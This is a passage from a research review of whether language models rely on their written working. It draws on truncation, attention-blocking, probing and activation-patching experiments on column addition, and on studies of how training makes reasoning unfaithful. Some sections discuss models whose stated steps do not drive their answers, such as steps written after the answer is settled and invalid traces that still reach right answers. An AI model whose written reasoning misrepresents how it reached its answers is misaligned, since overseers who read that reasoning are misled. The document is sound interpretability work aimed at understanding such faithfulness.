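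Dalton then counted an answer as settled only if it was right at one stopping point and at every later one. Halfway through the working, at most 18.8% of runs had settled on the right answer in any combination of writer and reader. Eighty percent of the way through, the maximum was 44.4%, and at the end the share ranged from 40.0% to 84.4%. These figures include workings that ended in a wrong answer, which partly explains why the final shares are not higher. The supplied text also left out the last part of each working, which often states the total. The late rise therefore probably does not come only from copying a stated total, although the model could still collect digits already worked out in the columns.

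Accuracy fell when the working was cut short. It would have stayed near its starting level if the models had been calculating the total from the question and giving it regardless of the written text. The fall rules out that simple form of the internal route, at least under this test. It does not show that the models calculate from the written working, because text can disrupt a model's answer even when the model isn't calculating from it.

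### Why a wrong answer halfway is not a lost answer

Dalton warns against reading the U as a sign that the model knew the total, forgot it, and worked it out again. The question is still in the input, so the model may still be able to calculate the total from it. The change is in the text just before the request.

If the working for 467 + 335 stops after "write 0 and carry 1" in the tens line, it contains the last two digits of the total, but an ordinary answer starts with the hundreds digit, which is worked out last. The most recent results are a column sum of 10 and a digit 0. After "Final answer:", the model may well write one of those, or a total put together from the finished columns, even if its activations still contain enough information to give 802. Dalton adds that the rise at the end could come from finishing the columns, assembling digits, recalculating the sum or checking it,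 and that the experiment cannot distinguish between these.

Cutting reasoning short has a different effect on multiple-choice questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut short the reasoning of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and had them choose among four letters. On general-knowledge questions that mostly required recall, the early answers usually matched the final one from the start. On very hard science questions, agreement began near chance and rose gradually as the reasoning went on. Neither set of questions produced a collapse like the one in addition. This may be partly because a model that has to pick a letter can't give a half-finished total, though the models and subject matter also differ.

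Forcing an immediate answer can also understate the importance of steps that only help later. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first, which led it to the right answer, 19. Accuracy jumped when the researchers let the model continue from that sentence 100 times, but the sentence appeared not to matter when they forced an answer right after it. Similarly, the units line of a sum doesn't give the total, but the next column needs its carry.

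Cutting reasoning short can also make stronger models less accurate than not reasoning at all. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens each of four large models normally used on competition mathematics problems, then limited them to a fraction of that. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17% right, against 53% when told to answer without reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash got 17% with a tenth of its usual tokens and 67% without reasoning. Grok 4.1 was the exception, and still got 83% right with a tenth of its usual tokens.

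Su and colleagues suggest that an unfinished chain leaves a model with quantities it has introduced but not resolved, and that the model then makes up a completion. This resembles the partial column sums above, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The reported percentages appear to be fractions of about 30 problems, and a hard token limit can end a response before it states any answer, which exact-match scoring counts as an error.

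Some of the fall in accuracy also depends on how developers trained the model. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to give the same answers from the first part of its reasoning as it would give after all of it. Models trained this way lost far less accuracy when researchers stopped them early. So a large drop may partly mean that a model has never had to answer partway through its working.

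Other models keep reasoning after being cut off. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that when researchers ended the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B very early, it continued reasoning in the part of the response reserved for the answer. An experimenter who allowed this would overestimate what the model could do with the shortened text. Dalton limited the intermediate answers in his second experiment to 16 tokens and dropped any that resumed the calculation. This excludes the extra reasoning, but the remaining answers come only from cases where the model answered at once.

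### Steps after the answer has settled

In the column workings, the answer usually settled late. In longer reasoning on harder problems it can settle early, with a good deal of text still to come. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied three open reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science problems. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it. The sentence that raised confidence most is what they call the commitment boundary:

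```
Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁        boundary = the sentence i with the largest Δᵢ
```

For GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise in confidence from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model tended to reach its answer in one step. Before that step, the model was sometimes fairly confident in a different answer, which it later dropped. After it, further sentences left the answer essentially unchanged, even when the model wrote that it was rechecking its result. The step came 13% to 23% of the way through the text for Google's Gemma 4 on many problems, and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS.

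The researchers then changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning on competition problems, each by up to 5. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers in it. In the other, they kept the full text and changed only numbers after the boundary.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
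|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Altering steps after the boundary clearly had less effect than altering steps before it, but the comparison is uneven. The original numbers were still in the text above the later alterations, whereas nothing correct followed the earlier ones. The boundary sentence may also be the first to state the result, in which case the jump in confidence could mean only that the model now has an answer to copy.

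Scalena and colleagues kept only problems where the reasoning helped, and discarded those the model could answer correctly without it. This rule would have excluded most of the sums in Dalton's replay test. Boppana and colleagues link how early an answer settles to the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues find that model family matters more.

Dalton's late settling fits a procedure that produces the leading digit last. A model that adds in columns has little left to write once it reaches the leftmost column, unless it checks its work. Scalena and colleagues caution that even steps with no effect on the forced answer may serve another purpose, such as preparing the model for a follow-up question.

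### Hiding lines from the model

Cutting the working short removes every later step, whereas blocking attention can hide a single line. Attention is the operation by which a model draws on the stored activations of earlier tokens while computing a new one. An experimenter can block attention to one line of the working at every layer, so that the line stays in the text but the model can't use it when computing later tokens.

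Bogdan and colleagues used this method on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and measured how much hiding a sentence changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. They checked the results against those from rewriting the text from each sentence onwards. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of 20 workings, but the average correlation was only 0.20. They list two weaknesses of the method: hiding a sentence puts the model in a condition unlike anything in its training, and a later sentence may have several sufficient causes, so removing one changes little.

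Dalton first applied the method to finished sums, with the text held fixed. For each hidden line i and later line j he calculated

```
D(i → j) = average over the tokens of line j of KL(P_normal ‖ P_blocked)
```

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is 0 when they are identical. Across 202 workings with 5,598 headings, sentences and steps, nearly all of the effect of hiding a line was on nearby lines. For Full, the average divergence was 1.424 for the line immediately after the hidden one and 0.022 for lines eleven or more places later. The effect on the answer came mostly from hiding lines in the last fifth of the working. A chain of columns should produce this pattern, since each carry directly affects only the next column, but neighbouring lines probably depend on one another most in most other texts too.

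Hiding a line usually did not lower the probability of the stated answer. On average that probability rose slightly, even where the probabilities of other tokens shifted a lot. The model can find each digit elsewhere in a complete working, so Dalton also tested what happens when the model has to write the rest itself.

### One line or two

For this test, Full wrote workings for 192 new four-digit sums. In 51 of them, Dalton could identify a line that adds in a carry and an earlier line that produces it, with enough text afterwards and suitable other lines for comparison. SFT, DPO and Full each continued from the same text by Full, with the chosen lines hidden until the end. For the sums each model got right with nothing hidden, Dalton counted how often hiding lines changed the digit in the carry's column.

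Hiding the line that applies the carry changed that digit little more often than hiding a random line. When Dalton also hid the line that produced the carry, Full changed the digit significantly more often than with a random pair of lines hidden. SFT's errors also increased, but within the margin of uncertainty, and the data do not establish a difference between the two models.

Hiding one line may not show whether the model needs the working, because the carry appears in more than one line. For 467 + 335, the units line ends with "carry 1" and the tens line adds 6 + 3 + carry 1. If the tens line is hidden, the model can take the carry from the units line, read 6 and 3 from the question, and add again. If only the units line is hidden, the carry is still in the tens line, next to the finished column sum. Hiding one line at a time would therefore make both lines look unnecessary, although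 the model may need at least one of them.

Dalton concludes more generally from this that when removing a single step has no effect, the step may still belong to a group that the model relies on, so the result is weak evidence that the model is only pretending to reason. The experiment by Scalena and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because they altered many numbers after the boundary at once, though they left the earlier text intact.

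The pair of carry lines also affected much more than one digit. This table shows how often each model got the entire total right:

| Model that continues | Nothing hidden | Random pair hidden | Both carry lines hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Full | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

By this measure SFT lost almost as much as Full, 36 points against 39. The percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so they may be based on fewer than the 51 sums, and a difference of a few points means little. Hiding a random pair lowered Full's score by 14 points, which gives a rough idea of how much damage blocking does whatever the lines contain.

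Losing only the value of a carry would usually make the total wrong by exactly one in that column, but hiding both carry lines also produced the most errors in other columns. More responses failed to end normally, especially from DPO and Full, and Dalton more often had to add "Final answer:" to get a total. He therefore does not attribute the whole effect to the missing carry. The models may also have lost track of which step they were on.

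The question stayed visible throughout, so a model could have recovered the carry by adding the digits again, or ignored the columns and calculated the whole total. In the replay test, Full got at least 34 of 36 four-digit sums right with no working. On these other four-digit sums, with the two lines hidden, it was right barely more than half the time. Full could do such sums unaided, but it did not reliably use that ability partway through a written one.

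## Whether the carry inside the model matches the carry on the page

Dalton's models got far more totals wrong when he hid both lines that recorded a carry, but that test doesn't show what their activations represented. While a model writes "6 + 3 + carry 1 =", a pattern in its activations may also represent the 1. That pattern could come from the page or from the model's own calculation based on the question, and it may or may not determine the next digit.

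*The Shape of Addition* (2026) infers the internal carry from a model's mistakes. If the model adds a column's digits correctly but writes a digit one too low, its carry was probably one too low. Other researchers examine the activations directly.

### Reading a value and changing it

The activations for one token at one layer are a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the Olmo model that Dalton studied). Call this list h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

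```
carry = 1  if  w · h + b > 0,  otherwise  0
```

Researchers run the model on sums whose carries they know, adjust the probe's parameters w and b until its predictions fit those carries, and then test the probe on new sums. Its accuracy has to be higher than the accuracy of always guessing the more common carry value.

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model calculated the carry. Whether a column carries depends almost entirely on the sum of its two digits, so a probe can usually compute the carry from a weighted total, even if the activations contain only copies of those digits.

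A probe may also detect a value that the model never uses. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, showed this in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The model had to name the capital of a given city's country, without the country appearing in the text. At the last token of the question, a simple classifier identified the country 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 on. But when Merin replaced all the activations at that token with those from a question about a city in another country, the answer stayed the same at every layer tested up to layer 20. The same replacement at the city's name, where the country was also readable, produced the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts.

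To find out whether a model uses a value, researchers have to change it. They can steer the model by shifting h in the direction that represents the value, or use activation patching, which replaces h with the activations from another problem. In 427 + 335 = 762, the units carry a 1 into the tens. If an experimenter switches only that carry to 0, the answer should become 752.

### Carry probes before and during the working

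Dalton trained probes on two of his copies of Olmo, SFT and Full. Each probe covered one column, one layer and one kind of position in the text. The table shows accuracy on 116 new sums, averaged over all 32 layers.

| Value | Where the probe reads | Guessing the commonest value | SFT | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry into the column | End of the question | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Carry into the column | Two thirds through the working | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
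| Carry into the column | Digits of the final answer | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |
| Result digit | End of the question | 25.2% | 22.8% | 22.7% |
| Result digit | Two thirds through the working | 25.2% | 19.4% | 20.6% |

The probes decoded the carries moderately well before the models wrote anything, but did little better than guessing two thirds of the way through the working. This may be because a model has less need to hold the carries internally once it is writing them down.

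The design of the probes is another possible explanation. The point two thirds of the way through a working falls in different columns in different workings, so a probe for the hundreds carry may be reading a token where the model is computing the thousands. The probes also had little training data. SFT supplied 192 sums and Full 125, of which only 17 had six digits.

Dalton's better probe scores at the end of the question, 71% to 74%, may not reflect carries that the model had calculated. The probes could have reached those scores from incomplete copies of the digits. Merin found that when the prompt is a bare addition, such as 247 plus 580, a probe at its last token can read the last digit of each number 96% to 100% of the time.

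The probes for result digits did worse than guessing, although both models got nearly all the shorter sums right when they answered immediately. The models may not calculate the total when the prompt asks for steps, or they may calculate it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Dalton also examined 30 places where a working adds a carry from an earlier column, just before the carry's value appears. He used the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that first converts a middle layer's activations into the form they would typically have at the last layer. At layer 23, the correct value typically ranked first or second among all tokens, which suggests that the carry inside the model matches the one it is about to write. But he got this result by decoding the activations with the base model's output layer. With Full's own output layer, the typical rank was 49,591. The carry added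 in such workings is also nearly always 1, so a high rank for 1 is weak evidence that the model had worked out that particular carry.

### Attempts to switch the carry

Dalton then tried to change the carry in three ways, each time using sums where the switch should alter only one digit of the answer. The first was steering along the probe's direction:

```
h′ = h + (μ₁₋c − h · u) u
```

Here u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, c is the true carry, and μ₁₋c is the average position along u of sums with the opposite carry. The formula moves h to that position along u and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Dalton applied it to one token at one layer, on 73 sums that both models could solve. He measured how much it raised the probability of the predicted wrong answer relative to the right one, and compared this with the effect of equally large shifts in random directions. The difference,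 on a log scale, was 0.004 for SFT and −0.002 for Full, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

The direction that best predicts the carry may not be the one the model uses. Dalton therefore tried distributed alignment search, which learns which part of the activations to swap between two problems so that the answer changes as expected from swapping the carry. After training on 1,024 pairs of four-digit sums, he tested the swap on 64 new pairs. It produced the expected answer in one pair (1.6%) for SFT and eight (12.5%) for Full. The swapped part made up about half of the activations, so the method had hardly isolated a carry.

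For Full, the swap usually had no effect. It changed the digit in the target column in nine pairs, and in eight of those the whole answer matched the one predicted for a switched carry. Eight cases are too few to rely on, but they fit the explanation that the swap sometimes changes a real carry better than they fit random damage.

The third method was activation patching. At layer 27, Dalton replaced the activations of the eight tokens just before the target column's calculation with those from a sum with the opposite carry. This did not produce the predicted answer in any of the 64 pairs.

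Those pairs used controlled problems, but Dalton also tried patching on workings that SFT and Full had written in their own way. He could line up only 15 of 128 pairs. These patches raised the odds of the predicted digit, relative to the original digit, by 23% to 46%. Patches from SFT worked about as well in Full as Full's own, so the two models probably represent the carry in a similar way. The effect on the complete answer was smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. Dalton treats these results as exploratory because the controlled test had failed.

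### Why the switch may have failed

The failures could mean that the models don't keep the carry as a separate internal value. For example, researchers found no carry feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds two-digit numbers. Dalton also points out that the carry may be spread over more tokens or layers than he changed, or stored in a form that no single direction captures.

A patch also leaves most of the evidence for the original carry in place, including the digits of the question. Hiding a single carry line did little harm in Dalton's attention experiments, and changing a few tokens' activations at one layer is a smaller intervention.

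The choice of where to patch was also shaky. Dalton screened 93 combinations of layer boundary and text length (31 boundaries, three lengths) on only 16 problems, so the best one may have come out ahead by luck. The chosen patch was also late in the network, at layer 27 of 32. Merin found that when Qwen2.5-7B answers small two-step problems directly, changing the activations at the question's digits stops affecting the answer after layer 23 of 28. If Olmo also stops using earlier tokens by about that depth, a patch at layer 27 comes too late to affect the answer.

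Dalton compared his interventions with random directions and with patches from the same problem. These comparisons show what an ineffective intervention looks like, but not that the method would detect a carry the model does use. Merin argues that a null result means little without a positive control, a case of similar strength where the method finds a value the researcher knows the model uses.

### Small sums worked out on the page

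Researchers have had more success with chains of one-digit sums. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024, published in conference proceedings in 2026), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After three examples, the models wrote their working in a fixed form, which for this problem ends "B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6".

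Researchers trained a probe for every token position and layer on 10,000 problems, none of which shared an equation with the 2,000 test problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, probes at positions within the question had at most 50.5% accuracy on the sub-answer B and 17.9% on the answer A. During the working, the best probes reached 100% for B and 97.4% for A. Accuracy for each value rose a few tokens before the model wrote it. Nine models from several developers showed the same pattern.

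Kudo and colleagues then used patching, replacing the activations for one equation at a time, across four layers together, with those from a problem with different numbers. Patching the written working often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, but patching the question had little effect. The 5 in "B = 5" depended on "B = 2 + 3" in the working, but hardly at all on the same equation in the question.

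When the model later wrote the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", it depended on "B = 5" and no longer on "B = 2 + 3". Kudo and colleagues conclude that the model reads the result from the page instead of recalculating it. If columns work the same way, a model would take a carry from the last place it appears. Zhu and colleagues' model did this when it followed a false carry written beside the correct product.

The value inside a model did not always match the value it wrote. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong sub-answer, probes had often found the right one inside the model a little earlier. In one case, B was 4 but the model wrote 0. Kudo and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suspect that the model confuses results with digits from the question.

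Qwen2.5-7B got 77.8% of these problems right without writing any steps, but when it did write them, its answers depended on them. This fits Dalton's replay test, where models that could add unaided still followed most of the faulty workings.

### How far the two tasks compare

In Kudo and colleagues' problems, B is like a carry because one step produces it and the next step needs it. But every value is a single digit, so no column carries, and a model can recall each sum as if from an addition table. A carry is also harder to isolate than B, because the model can usually recompute it from the digits of the question.

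The experiments also used different standards. Kudo and colleagues replaced everything the model held about an equation, including its digits, with what it held for another problem, and counted a success when the answer matched that problem's. If the replacement turns "1 + 5" into "1 + 6", an answer of 7 shows that the model calculates from that line, but it doesn't show that any single internal value for B controls the result. Dalton tried to change one value and leave everything around it alone. The two results are compatible because a model may calculate from a written line even when no one can find a way to change one number in it separately.

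Merin ran a narrower test on the same kind of problem, in a format where Qwen2.5-7B writes only "b = 5, a = 6". Merin changed only the part of the activations that represented b, at the digit the model had written for b. The answer a, which appears four tokens later, changed to match in 81% of pairs. So researchers can switch a written intermediate value inside a model. Merin notes that this result was close to guaranteed, since the activations at a written digit must represent that digit.

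Merin also tested whether the model works out b before it starts writing. A probe read b correctly 64% of the time before the working began, somewhat more often than Kudo and colleagues found. But when Merin replaced all the activations at the end of b's equation in the question, or at the question's last token, the b that the model then wrote in Kudo and colleagues' format never changed in any of the 40 pairs tested. This check covered only layer 12 and above, so it doesn't show what the lower layers pass on.

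For direct answers, Merin replaced the activations at all five tokens between b's equation and the token before the answer, at every layer. If those tokens carried b forward on its own, the answer should have changed in a predictable way. This happened in 0.2% to 0.3% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin changed the activations at one of the digits that make up b. In pairs that also had different final answers, the replacement produced the other problem's answer about 8% of the time, so the model may carry some weaker combination of values forward. The model seems to go back to the digits late, without first storing b.

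### Moving activations in and out of written reasoning

Two other studies patched between a run with written reasoning and one without. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with those from a prompt that had no reasoning. They measured how far this lowered the log probability of the correct answer, Δcot, and how far the same change at random other tokens lowered it, Δctrl. Their CoT Mediation Index at each layer is

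```
CMI = max(0, Δcot − Δctrl) / (Δcot + Δctrl)
```

with a score of 0 when both drops are tiny. If the reasoning tokens cause a drop of 0.3 and the random tokens a drop of 0.1, the score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

DialoGPT-large's scores on 20 school word problems ranged from 0 to 0.868, and five problems scored 0. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues report that problems with more calculation tended to score higher. The evidence is thin because the reasoning came from the dataset rather than the model. A score of 0 also doesn't prove that the model ignored the reasoning. As they point out, the model may have moved the information from the reasoning tokens to other tokens in lower layers, where a patch higher up can't remove it.

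Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, took the activations of one token in a written solution to a word problem and patched them into the last token of a prompt that asked for only the answer. They repeated this for every token of the solution at half of the layers, so a 150-token solution in Llama 3.1 8B gave 2,400 patches. Llama got 84.6% of the problems right with written steps and 8.7% without. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including many that Llama had got wrong with written steps.

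That figure is weak evidence that single tokens contain whole solutions, because each problem had thousands of attempts and needed only one success. Depending on the layer, about 18% to 33% of Llama's patches succeeded. A random vector of the same size also worked in 20.7% of the cases where the real patch had.

What the model wrote after the patch matters more. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it went on to write a full solution, but 10.8% of the time when it gave only an answer, hardly more than without a patch. Most of the benefit therefore came from patches that got the model writing steps again, and writing those steps led it to the right answer. Patches from numbers, including the results of earlier steps, succeeded less often than patches from verbs. If the activations for the written results had carried the solution, Mehrafarin and colleagues should have found the opposite.

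### A sum that the model never writes

In Merin's other experiment, Ouro-1.4B, a looped transformer that runs its layers up to four times, answered word problems of the form a + b − c without writing out a + b. For example, a child has some stickers, gets more and then uses some. Merin looked for a + b in the activations at the tens digit of the answer, just before the model wrote the units digit.

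A probe alone couldn't settle whether the two carries match, because traces of the question's numbers reach the end of a prompt. Merin had shown this with minimal pairs, prompts identical except for one token. In Ouro, a probe that compared ten versions of a question differing in a single digit could identify that digit at the end of the prompt at least 92% of the time. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, did so 15% to 23% of the time. The colour of some benches in an irrelevant sentence also left a readable trace. A probe can therefore miss a number that is present, or appear to find a + b when the activations contain only a and b.

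Merin wrote a second version of each problem to separate a calculated sum from copies of its parts. In this version, someone takes b stickers away, so the model needs a − b. A model that calculates the intermediate value should represent a + b in the first version and a − b in the second. After Merin removed what the copied numbers and the answer could explain, a + b accounted for 0.6% of the remaining variation in the activations in the first version, and a − b for 0.4%. In the second version, a + b accounted for 0.1% and a − b for 0.8%. The value each problem called for explained more of the variation, but the signal was very small. It could also have come from the finished answer with c added back, which gives the same number.

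Merin then replaced the part of the activations that represented a + b with the same part from another problem, at the end of each of the first three loops. The digit Ouro wrote changed to match in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. Replacing the part that represented the answer changed the digit in 91% of pairs. Under the rule Merin had set in advance, a + b counted as unused, but Merin later judged that rule weak and now calls the question unresolved.

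The 4% is far below the 81% for a written b in Qwen2.5-7B. The gap exaggerates what writing the value down contributes, because the models and problems differ and a written digit is the easiest possible target. But in the two-step problems Merin tested, the only intermediate value that clearly controlled the answer was one the model had already written.

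## How training decides whether the working is used

Training on correct text does not determine whether a model uses its written working, so two models can write identical columns but calculate their totals differently. Training adjusts a model's parameters to make each next token of a text more probable. In the working for 467 + 335, the model can predict the 0 in the tens place by adding 6, 3 and the written carry of 1. It can also ignore the written carry and work out from the 7 and 5 in the question that there must be one. Both methods always give the same digit when the working is correct, so training penalises neither.

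### Random steps, correct totals

Lee and colleagues trained small models on scratchpads that list a digit and a carry for each column, but deliberately replaced the digits, the carries or both with random ones while leaving the totals correct. These models needed more examples than models trained on correct scratchpads, but they still reached full accuracy when given enough. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model can use the information in its steps, but can also gradually learn to add while disregarding them.

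That conclusion is strongest for the models trained with both random digits and random carries. If only the carries are random, the digits in the scratchpad are still correct, and the model can copy them into the total. If only the digits are random, the model can add the correct carries to the digits in the question. When both are random, the scratchpad contains no information about the sum, so the model must have computed the answer internally.

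*Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes a similar result for problems whose steps a program can check. Models trained on steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as models trained on correct steps, and better on problems unlike those in training. Training on correct steps doesn't guarantee valid working either. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained on valid solutions to grade-school maths problems sometimes wrote invalid steps but gave the right answer. The share of its right answers with invalid steps rose from 0.5% to 7.5% and then 31.6% as the problems got longer.

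### A step that is sometimes wrong

Ordinary training text falls somewhere between perfect steps and random ones. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, varied how often the steps were wrong. They trained small three-layer models from scratch on two million chains of the form a × b − c, then d − c, then the result. For example:

```
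2 × 9 − 19  →  18 − 19  →  96
```

All arithmetic is modulo 97, so 97 is added or subtracted until the result lies between 0 and 96. Here 18 − 19 is −1, which becomes 96. In half of the chains, the second operation is addition instead.

The researchers added two kinds of noise. With probability ε₁, they replaced a or b in the question with a random number but kept the original step and result, so the step and result agreed with each other but not with the question. With probability ε₂, they replaced d in the step, so the result fitted the question but not the step. A model that always calculates from the step therefore mispredicts the result in about a fraction ε₂ of the chains, and one that always calculates from the question does so in about a fraction ε₁.

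Wang and colleagues call it stepwise reasoning when the result depends only on d − c, and skip-step reasoning when it depends only on the question. These are pure forms of the written and internal routes, respectively. The copying route isn't available because the result doesn't appear earlier in the text.

To tell skip-step from stepwise models, they replaced d with a random number in each of 1,000 test chains and counted how often the model's most probable result stayed the same. A purely skip-step model would give the same result every time, while a purely stepwise model would do so about 1% of the time, because the random number occasionally matches the original.

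When the training chains contained no noise, hardly any answers stayed the same. The models had learned to use the step, although calculating from the question would have fitted the training data equally well. As noise in the step increased, the share of unchanged answers stayed close to zero up to a threshold and then rose steeply. The threshold depended on the level of noise in the question and was higher than that level, so over some range models kept using the step even though the question was more reliable than the step. With 1% noise in the question and 10% in the step, the model calculated from the question, so the threshold for 1% question noise lies between 1% and 10%.

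### Why the easier calculation wins

Wang and colleagues argue that training favours the simpler rule when two rules predict about equally well. Calculating the answer from the written step takes one operation, while calculating it from the question takes two. A model will therefore learn to calculate from the question only if doing so is sufficiently more accurate.

They tested this in two ways. First, they made the question harder, using (a + b) × c − d, and the models kept using the step at higher noise levels. This is only suggestive, because they also changed the modulus from 97 to 29. Second, they swapped the question and the step, so that a chain read 18 − 19, then 2 × 9 − 19, then 96. With no noise in the data, the model still calculated from 18 − 19, so it used the simpler expression even though the other was nearer the answer.

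Column addition involves a similar choice between two routes, although Wang and colleagues did not study it. To write the hundreds digit of 467 + 335, a model that reads the written carry has to do one short addition, while a model that ignores it also has to check the tens and units columns. When the tens digits don't add up to 9, the tens column alone determines the carry, so reading the written carry saves much less computation. If larger models also learn the simpler route, they should depend on a written carry most when the digits in the next column to the right add up to 9.

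Zhu and colleagues' results on long multiplication fit this account. Their model most often ignored a false number when it was multiplying by 0 or 1, where it could easily get the partial product from the question.

Wang and colleagues tested easy cases like these directly, with less convincing results. They trained models on chains such as (a − b) × c, then d × c, then the result, this time modulo 38. When c was 0, 2 or 19, changing d affected the model's predictions less than in other chains, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model was skipping the step. But when c is 0, the result is 0 whatever d is, and when c is 19, the result depends only on whether d is odd or even. Changing d would therefore often leave the result the same even if the model calculated faithfully from the step.

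### Routes that change during training

A model's route can also change while it is still training. Wang and colleagues followed one model that trained with 1% noise in the question and 10% in the step:

| Phase | What the model does | Accuracy on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Learns where the operators and arrows go | Low |
| Stepwise | Calculates from the step | About 90% |
| Mixed | Gives the result if step and question agree, and otherwise spreads its probability almost evenly over all numbers | Flat |
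| Skip-step | Calculates from the question | About 99% |

The two accuracies match the limits set by the noise. A model that relies on the written step can reach only about 90%, because the step is wrong 10% of the time. The question is wrong only 1% of the time, so a model that relies on it can reach about 99%. When the two disagree, the question is right about 11 times out of 12 (0.1 × 0.99 against 0.01 × 0.9). Further training therefore strongly favors switching from the step to the question.

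During the mixed phase, the model became less certain of its answers on average, even though its training loss, which measures its prediction errors, kept falling. The model seems to have compared the step with the question before answering, which Wang and colleagues call implicit self-verification. This resembles the hybrid that Dalton describes, in which a model checks its own total against the written one.

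Other noise levels gave different results. With 10% noise in both the question and the step, the model stayed in the mixed phase until training stopped after 62,500 training steps, or 16 passes through the data. With 10% in the question and 1% in the step, it remained stepwise. The outcome also depended on chance, because models trained on three random samples of the same kind of data changed phase at different times and sometimes finished in different phases. A five-layer model passed quickly through the stepwise and mixed phases and then calculated from the question. Wang and colleagues warn that long training on worked examples may reduce a model's reliance on its written steps.

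Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, saw the opposite order. They trained 12-layer models on made-up facts about 1,000 entities, and then on questions such as which of three people is tallest, or how to rank them by height. In the worked examples, the model first wrote each person's height and then the answer. The researchers measured the share of questions where the model gave a right answer but wrong steps. Early in training this share was near zero, because the model got neither the steps nor the answers right. In the middle of training the model often gave right answers with wrong steps, but late in training the share fell back to near zero. On harder questions, the share was larger and fell later.

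Pengmei and colleagues think the models found a shortcut to the answer before they learned to follow the procedure. The gap between answer and step scores is weak evidence for this on its own, because a model can reach the right answer from a wrong step. If it writes 66 instead of 65 as the height of the shortest of three people, it will still name the right person as tallest when it calculates from that number. A misplaced carry would always make the total wrong if the model calculated from it. For the ranking questions, the researchers also gave partial credit for answers but none for partly correct steps, which widens the gap.

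The two studies seem to give conflicting advice, since Pengmei and colleagues recommend longer training to make steps and answers agree. Differences in how accurate the steps were probably explain much of the conflict. Pengmei and colleagues' training steps were always correct, so a model gained no accuracy by abandoning them, whereas Wang and colleagues' model switched to answering from the question because its steps were wrong 10% of the time.

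### Training the steps away

Training can also remove the written route on purpose. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained models to multiply with written steps, then deleted the steps a little at a time while training continued. For 12 × 34, the model writes the partial products 48 and 360 and then 408. All the numbers are reversed, which makes them easier to predict:

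```
2 1 × 4 3 =  8 4 + 0 6 3  →  8 0 4
2 1 × 4 3 =    4 + 0 6 3  →  8 0 4
2 1 × 4 3 =      + 0 6 3  →  8 0 4
...
2 1 × 4 3 =               →  8 0 4
```

Each deletion leaves the model with slightly more to work out before it writes the next token. Deng and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 117 million parameters, and about 808,000 training problems for each size of multiplication. The table shows how often it was right:

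| Digits in each number | Steps written out | Trained to answer at once | Steps deleted gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

Zhu and colleagues' model has nearly 13 times as many parameters as Deng and colleagues' model, and it failed completely on four-digit problems when it answered directly. The comparison is loose, because Deng and colleagues reversed the digits and used about nine times as many training problems. But within Deng and colleagues' experiment, the model, the problems and the digit order were the same in every column. Low question-only accuracy can therefore reflect how a model learned, and doesn't prove the model is too small for the calculation.

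Accuracy was lower when the researchers deleted 16 tokens of working per pass through the training data instead of 8, or deleted from the end of the working instead of the beginning. With 11-digit numbers the model needed some written steps, but a version trained with part of the working deleted got more than 70% right and ran four times as fast as the version that wrote everything. On school word problems, Mistral 7B was right 68% of the time with written steps, 51% after gradual deletion and 38% when trained to answer directly.

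Partway through this training, a model writes only the end of its working. For example, it might calculate the digits 8 4 internally and start writing at 0 6 3. An experimenter who altered the written digits could find that the answer depends on them, but would learn nothing about the digits the model left out.

Later work explains some of what happens during the deletion. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* found that a model trained this way had learned how digits far apart in the question combine, while a model trained on answers alone had not. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that training of this kind can succeed on parity problems, which ask whether the number of 1s in a list is odd or even.

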